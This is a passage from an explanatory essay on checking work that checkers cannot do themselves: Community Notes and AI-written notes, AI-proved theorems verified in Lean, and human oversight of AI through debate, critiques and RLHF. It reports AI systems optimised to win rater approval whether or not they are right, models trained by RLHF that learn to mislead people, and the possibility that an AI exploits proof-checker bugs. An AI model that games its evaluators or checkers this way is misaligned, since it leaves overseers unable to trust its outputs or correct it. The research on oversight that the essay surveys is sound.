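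The model also accounts for only one divide between raters. The 2022 version gave each rater a single number for viewpoint, because adding a second number barely improved the predictions. If experts and laypeople disagreed about a note on vaccines, and their disagreement did not follow political lines, the model would have no term for it.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing Twitter users posts with and without notes. In a survey in late 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a larger survey in 2022, notes chosen by the new method reduced agreement by 26%. These surveys show that the notes persuaded people, but a convincing note that was wrong would have produced the same result.

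There are fewer independent checks of accuracy. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X's parent company, cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). That is a very good result, but volunteers can consult a great deal of published research and many existing fact-checks on those subjects.

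*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) points out that volunteers also frequently rely on the work of professional fact-checkers when they write notes. The good record of Community Notes therefore partly reflects laypeople recognising expert work, and it does not show how well they would do without that work.

### Speed, coverage and the move to Facebook

A note can help only if it appears while people are still reading the post. Miller and colleagues cite two studies in which notes reduced the further spread of misleading posts by 46% and 62%. But X effectively requires at least ten ratings, and approval from raters on both sides, before it displays a note. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), criticism that notes appeared too slowly led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

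Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. This is partly because Wojcik and colleagues preferred to miss some good notes rather than display bad ones.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured how often posts that readers had doubted received notes from volunteers. They sampled questions from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Of the 29,294 posts, volunteers had written notes on 15.6%, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. The posts with displayed notes were somewhat more popular, with 5.3% of all the likes.

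Many of the other posts did not need a correction. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true and the rest, about 9,250 posts, false. Even if all 968 posts with a displayed note were among those rated false, notes would have covered only about a tenth of them. Grok's verdicts are imperfect, but in an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, an older version of Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% against 59.3%).

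Readers also don't see notes that confirm a post is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts in the sample, but X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post potentially misleading. Wack and Warren argue that this matters because people reject true news as well as believe false news.

Volunteers choose which notes to rate, so organised groups can interfere. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked its Telegram subscribers, of whom there were more than 160,000, to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Allen and colleagues had warned about this weakness. In their own design, they chose who rated which article, so a hostile group could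 not volunteer to rate a particular one.

Despite these problems, other companies have copied the idea. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta likewise publishes a note only when people who normally disagree find it helpful. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* concludes that such systems are valuable but cannot replace professional fact-checkers. If volunteers depend on fact-checkers' articles for evidence, ending the programmes that pay for those articles could make the notes worse.

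### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to write notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones it displays. Over the following year, the number of notes that passed each day rose by 86%. The largest of these programs is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues. On posts where other writers also proposed notes, it submitted the first note 60% of the time. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had received notes only from AI writers and 30% only from humans.

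The Community Writer picks posts that are likely to get a successful note. Two language models, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then research the post and draft up to three notes each. Another program, trained on volunteers' past ratings, chooses the best draft from each model, and further programs reject drafts that seem unlikely to pass. After submission, the software monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers' time, since the Community Writer's notes made up 52% of the displayed notes but used only 22% of the ratings.

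Volunteers now also rate notes that the Community Writer, an AI system, has optimised to win their approval. A human writer may also learn what raters like, but the Community Writer does so on a much larger scale. If raters favour a neutral tone and a respectable link, the system will supply both, whether or not the source supports the claim. A "helpful" rating could then be weaker evidence of accuracy than it was when people wrote the notes. X's success figures cannot show whether this has happened, because they count the notes that raters approved. Fact-checkers could test it by checking a random sample of displayed AI and human notes without knowing which were which.

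## Checking mathematical proofs that few could write

Unlike most news stories, a mathematical proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to decide whether it is correct. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians confirmed some of them within a day, including one whose proof is far too long for anyone to read.

### Finding factors and multiplying them

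Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, ending with 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number means almost ten times as many primes to try, while the multiplication takes only slightly longer. Faster ways to find factors exist, but the publicly known ones are so slow for numbers with hundreds of digits that much of the internet's encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring them.

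Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is such a proof for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The definition doesn't require such a proof when the answer is no. A school can prove that a clash-free timetable exists by producing one, but if none exists, there may be no short way to show it.

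The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether there is also a quick way to answer every question in NP. The answer matters for mathematics because one such question is whether a theorem has a proof of at most a thousand pages in a formal language. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines.

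### A counterexample that anyone can test

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture implied that no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

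In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came from work by Claude Fable, an AI model. Terence Tao writes it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map turns three numbers x, y and z into three others, the last of which is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last number is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The other eight calculations also need only school arithmetic.

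The last step is to check that the determinant is constant. It equals −2 everywhere. Confirming this by hand takes some calculus, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short computer program that does it. Finding the map was much harder. A determinant of this kind could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map.

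Understanding the counterexample also takes longer than checking it. Most of Tao's post explains why the map works, and he still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step. Someone who doesn't know why the map works can still correctly conclude that the conjecture is false.

### Nine mathematicians and a written proof

Most open problems cannot be settled by a single object that people can test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the proof, in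 which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. No drawing could show such a small difference, so people had to follow the argument to check the result.

Graders needed to know the methods used in the proof, but they didn't need to be familiar with the problem. OpenAI asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. Two others had never heard of the problem but could follow the solution.

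Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to construct a counterexample and failed, yet he would have accepted this one for any journal without hesitation. The gap between what he could assess and what he could produce may have been mainly a matter of search, however. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble them for that search, since most experts thought the conjecture was true.

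Victor Wang adds that checking went fairly smoothly because the final argument is only a few pages long and requires one or two semesters of graduate number theory. People might have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof. Wood warns that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A written proof leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, and a reader who cannot fill them in has to trust the author. The students in Hamburg who gave full marks to faulty algorithms were also grading written arguments.

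Experts miss errors too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating a large body of algebra into a form that computers can check.

### How a proof checker works

In such a translation, every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Here is a simplified proof that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even.

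| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| a = 2k and b = 2m, for some whole numbers k and m | Definition of "even" |
| a + b = 2k + 2m | Substitution |
| 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) | Distributive law |
| a + b is even | Definition of "even" |

If the third step read 2k + 2m = 2km, no rule would justify it, and the checker would reject the proof however elegant the writing or famous the author. The checker doesn't need to know why the author chose these steps, though choosing them is the part that takes insight. But the author has to spell everything out.

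Lean, the proof checker behind most of the results below, uses more basic rules than these. Its kernel, a small program, makes the final check of every proof, whatever the subject. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, obtained with Anthropic's models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

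Proof checkers can have bugs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining flaws. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a sharp rise in bugs discovered in 2026, but had not seen an AI try to exploit one without being asked.

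The usual remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, and the checkers' errors are more plausibly independent than those of jurors who have all heard the same witness. Breitner also wrote one of the checkers that come with a formal proof that they are correct.

### What each check asked of people

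OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. It came with a Lean version, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human appeared to have understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. If she had been refereeing it for a journal, that might have been reason enough to reject it.

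In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are quick to compute. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. When 新智元 reported on the proofs a day or two later, no mathematician had checked them by hand. But in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers the Lean versions stronger evidence of correctness than a journal would normally require.

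| Result | What the AI systems produced | What people had to check | Knowledge they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | One explicit map | A determinant and the images of three points | Basic calculus |
| Unit distance conjecture | A written proof | Every step of the argument | Graduate number theory |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean | That the formal theorem is the intended one | Lean and the definitions involved |
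| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines of Lean | The same, using a statement that experts had already vetted | Lean and the definitions involved |

Lean checks the proof itself, so people only have to read the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. Even specialists now rely on this. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that went beyond his own 2016 theorem. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because a Lean version supposedly existed, though he expected to need some time to digest it.

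The record so far supports this trust. OpenAI published 372 results in all on the day it released the Unique Games proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. By 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results that had needed retracting, none of which had a Lean proof.

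### Proving the wrong statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. This is sometimes easy. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes a four-line statement of the theorem. The statement is that for whole numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3 and the others are greater than 0, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Anthropic's AI agents wrote a proof of it that is about 13 million lines long.

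A small error in the statement could still make the result worthless. If the statement began at n = 4, Lean would accept a correct proof that left out cubes. If it required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of the empty claim. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, lists altered bounds and empty claims among the common errors AI systems make when translating mathematics into Lean. An earlier system produced a faithful translation within four attempts for 19.4% of 175 Olympiad problems. Zhang's system, which also checks the meaning of its translations, did so for 87.4%.

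A well-known mismatch occurred in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of an Erdős problem. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert, warned in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was right. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key condition, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle had therefore solved a weaker problem than the one that interested mathematicians. The proof was valid, and the formal statement may even have matched Erdős's words, so no proof checker could have found the mistake.

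People took more care with the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that exact statement. Newer research may have no vetted statement to compare against. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that stops to ask a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading, because only the author knows which one is right.

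A correct formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem still holds. But mathematicians learn from the written argument and build on it, so an error there could mislead them.

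Judging whether a theorem matters is a separate task that requires knowing the field. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, asks whether each AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. He gives the unit distance disproof a qualified yes, because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

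### Random questions to a stronger prover

A grader can sometimes check a claim without seeing a full proof, by asking questions that a liar could not reliably answer. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if the friend is right all 20 times, the man can be nearly certain that the colours differ, although he still cannot see the difference.

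Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. They usually require that a false claim be accepted at most a third of the time, whatever the prover does. *The QMA Singularity* points out that this figure is a convention, since repeating the exchange can make the risk as small as one likes.

Random tests work well on algebra because two different polynomials can agree at only a small share of points. Without working out the whole Jacobian determinant, someone could choose x, y and z at random from the whole numbers up to a million and calculate the determinant there. Its degree is at most 18, so unless it is −2 everywhere, it equals −2 at no more than 18 in every million of these points. The chance that two random tests would both miss the error is at most about one in three billion.

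In 1990 Adi Shamir used this property of polynomials to prove that, in an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing time can check a prover's answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. These include problems for which no short written proof seems to exist, such as who wins certain board games on very large boards. The idea also inspired the method of debate between AI systems. The verifier must keep its random choices secret until the prover has committed to an answer, just as the coin test works only if the friend can't see the coin.

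### Why most work does not qualify

All these methods require a precisely stated claim and a fixed test of whether an answer supports it. The claim "this essay is persuasive" is imprecise and has no fixed test. Two teachers can agree about every sentence of an essay and still disagree about the grade, because no rule determines how much a fresh idea makes up for a weak ending.

A precise diagnosis, such as "this patient has appendicitis", is either true or false, but symptoms and scans only make it more or less likely, and some may be misleading. A proof checker could confirm that the diagnosis follows from the doctor's assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true of this patient. Plans have the same problem, and they also depend on how other people will react. Graders can check parts of such work, such as the arithmetic in a budget or whether a dose is within the recommended range,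 but these checks don't show that the plan as a whole is good.

Computer programs come closer, because programmers can state formally what a program should do and prove that it does so. But the statement has to capture everything they want. If they require only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. They also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For software that schedules a hospital's operations, writing complete requirements could be as hard as writing the program.

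## People judging the answers of AI systems

No proof checker can verify that medical advice is sound or a summary is fair, so AI companies ask people to rate such work. Typically, raters compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they think is better. The company trains a second program to predict their choices, then trains the model to give answers that this program scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from ones that only sound true, RLHF will teach the model to sound truthful.

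Raters now often know less than the models they rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of more than 420 people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on the same questions. The majority answer of three to five people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 44% and 68%. Experts do better than these people, but the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the best models have also passed expert scores on many well-defined tasks. None of these scores measures how well people judge answers.

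### Questions that experts can answer

Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the problem is how to supervise a system on a task that you cannot do yourself. This is hard to study directly, because researchers cannot tell whether the supervisor judged the system's answers correctly if nobody can check those answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers show whether they succeeded.

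Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People who could question a chatbot did better on exam and reading questions than either people or the chatbot alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the chatbot's. The pattern does not prove their explanation, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

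A person can outscore a chatbot without assessing any of its answers, by copying it only on the questions they can't answer themselves. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A chatbot is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the chatbot on the other 70% of the questions instead of guessing, they score 72%, which is higher than either scores alone. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the same strategy beats it by only 1.5 points.

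### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would usually win even if the judge knew much less than the debaters.

Michael and colleagues tested this with people as debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and each debater defended one. The debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had read the story but had to defend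 the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, with AI models as debaters and advisers. The software generated 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Khan and colleagues, AI debaters |
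|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| One adviser | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| No help | Not measured | Not measured | 60% |

People who can read the whole story are right about 90% of the time, and the best debates brought judges close to that level. Debate between AI models did not help in the earlier experiment, where the models often reused quotations and seldom answered each other's arguments. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters were probably better because of selection among 16 versions.

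Single advisers misled judges mainly by leaving out evidence. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the cases where a judge with a human adviser chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In nearly half of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Better debaters could avoid some of these mistakes, but they would also be better at lying.

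Judges were also too sure of themselves. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who gives both answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges with a human adviser averaged −1.24, so they would have done better not to listen to the adviser at all. The formula punishes confident mistakes severely. A judge who gives the right answer only 5% loses 4.3 points.

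Khan and colleagues' judges were more cautious. If they had given only the verdicts they were at least 75% sure of, they would still have decided 65% of the questions and been right on 94% of those.

The comparison with a single adviser favors debate, because the adviser was wrong half of the time and few people would use an AI system that was wrong so often. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser defended the right one. If the adviser had been right in 90% of cases and the judges had been as accurate as before with both right and wrong advice, they would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had always believed the adviser.

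The expertise gap in these experiments was also unusual, because the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the judge could understand every sentence of it. Khan and colleagues add that their result depends on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story to fit the wrong answer.

### Debates without a hidden text

More recent experiments used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The AI debaters and advisers cited scientific sources they had been given, and the judges could ask questions.

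Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser, who again defended a randomly chosen side. Advisers lowered accuracy most when they argued against judges who were right at the start, only 49% of whom still gave the right answer at the end. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was large among judges with mainstream views (71% against 56%). Among sceptics it was smaller and could be due to chance (69% against 64%). The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which also covers claims about climate change, reports an advantage of 4 to 10 percentage points.

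Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the debaters' special access to sources. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier experiments, debated using only their general knowledge. Members of the public each judged one question about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

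Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below 50%, so answering at random the second time would also have improved their score. The percentages imply that there were only about 92 of these judges, which gives the 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points. Accuracy after a debate rises to 61% if we include judges from another part of the study, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it. That is better than chance but far below the 88% for stories with verified quotations.

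Carro and colleagues report their best results for small groups that voted. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But the individual verdicts behind these votes were right 61% of the time, so voting added only a few points. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found that raters who saw an AI-written debate were no better at judging whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate than raters who worked alone. Both groups could search the web. The debate consisted of two analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Each side made its case only once, though, so neither could answer the other.

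Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge can check the decisive evidence on the spot. This fits the experiment with opposed advisers and math problems, in which exchanging reasons helped people with easy problems but not hard ones. Weak debaters cannot explain the difference, since the experiment with the lowest final accuracy used the strongest model.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can also help a rater by listing the faults in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were usually better at criticising their own work, although its faults were harder to find.

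*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports a similar experiment with computer programs. OpenAI had people insert bugs into code, then compared critiques by AI models with critiques by the contractors it paid to review ChatGPT's work. The AI critics caught many more of the bugs. The contractors knew the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on a task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge the code required. Better human reviewers would probably have narrowed the gap.

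AI critics also report faults that do not exist. Jain and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a critic that looks for more faults also reports more false ones. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound programs. Only 8 of its 35 warnings are then genuine, and the rater has to work out which. A specific warning is easier to check than a whole program, since the rater can run the line in question and see what happens. But in a legal argument or a medical plan, telling a real fault from a false one may take the same knowledge as finding the fault in the first place.

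### Judges who already have the AI's answer

In practice, raters usually see the AI system's answer and know that the system is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments under these conditions, with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that a 2023 AI model answered 75% of them correctly.

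In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to the model about each one and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% of the model, which was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions.

| | Person was right in the end | Person was wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
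| Model was right (576 cases) | about 473 | about 103 |
| Model was wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

People corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but rejected about 103 of its right answers. They often corrected a mistake by noticing that the model had contradicted itself or by piecing the answer together from several replies. In 20 of the 72 cases, however, the model gave the right answer when they asked. People who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but this difference could be due to chance.

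The general rule is simple. Suppose an AI system is right a share a of the time, and a judge rejects a share r of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The judge does better than someone who always agrees with the system only if

(1 − a)c > ar.

In this experiment the system was right 75% of the time. Judges corrected about 38% of its mistakes and wrongly rejected about 18% of its right answers, so they corrected about 9% of all answers and wrongly rejected about 13%. Correcting more answers than they wrongly reject becomes much harder for judges as the system improves. If it is right 95% of the time, a judge who wrongly rejects just 5% of its right answers has to correct more than 95% of its mistakes.

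People had more time and better tools in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the model's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which the same model had written to help them check its answer.

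The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, about as often as the model was. Experts thought that only about 40% of the lists' suggestions would help a non-expert. People's online research also failed to expose the model's mistakes. After 20 minutes of it, they were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. An AI answer usually contains many claims, and most of them may be true even if the conclusion is false. In one Lojban question, the model explained how to translate "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both possible answers. Someone who checked that explanation would find it correct and might trust the model more, without learning anything about which answer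 was right. Another reason may be that the model probably got some questions wrong because the available sources are confusing, and these would confuse a human researcher too.

A small comparison group supports the idea that the AI's answers influenced people's conclusions. Ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied about three times as much. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers apparently pulled everyone's scores towards the model's, which helped those who would have done worst and held back those who would have done best. However, the group had only ten people, and the researchers did not assign them to it at random.

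Jain and colleagues found that the effect of AI help depends on which parts of the AI's work people see. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters only the search results and quotations the AI had found worked better. This raised accuracy to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help).

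Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5 points on the others, which could be chance. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies partly on giving human raters AI assistance, but warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it, in which case their ratings would only repeat the AI's verdict.

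### Answers trained to win approval

The AI systems in these experiments did not learn from the judges' mistakes. In RLHF they can, because training rewards whatever raters approve of. Suppose raters approve 90% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 60% of its answers are right, raters approve 66% of its answers overall. Training can raise this figure by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more convincing. If raters come to approve 70% of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 82%, although the model is no more accurate. The company training the model may conclude from the higher ratings that it has improved.

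*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval taught models to persuade people even when the models were wrong. Rewarding models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test made them more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this was partly because the reward did not depend on how well the models explained their answers, so people were often unsure whether to believe them.

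AI systems have also become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems and people competed to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of a persuasion tournament. They could choose their topics, do research in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them.

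The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts did as well as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This advantage could mislead a less informed judge, who can check only a few claims and may take the number of facts in an answer as a sign that it is right. The debate experiments limited the advantage by capping length. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words per debate in total, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn. Their results may not hold if the debaters can write as much as they like.

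Persuasive skill is less dangerous if both sides have it. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers. In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more. But these were the debates with verified quotations, where the honest side could always point to the text. Without such evidence, the honest side may have less of an advantage.

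### Choosing, training and paying raters

Optimists about human oversight can reply that most of these raters were members of the public who spent a few minutes on each question. A company could choose the best raters, train them, give them more time and better tools, and pay them for being right. The evidence that these measures help is mixed.

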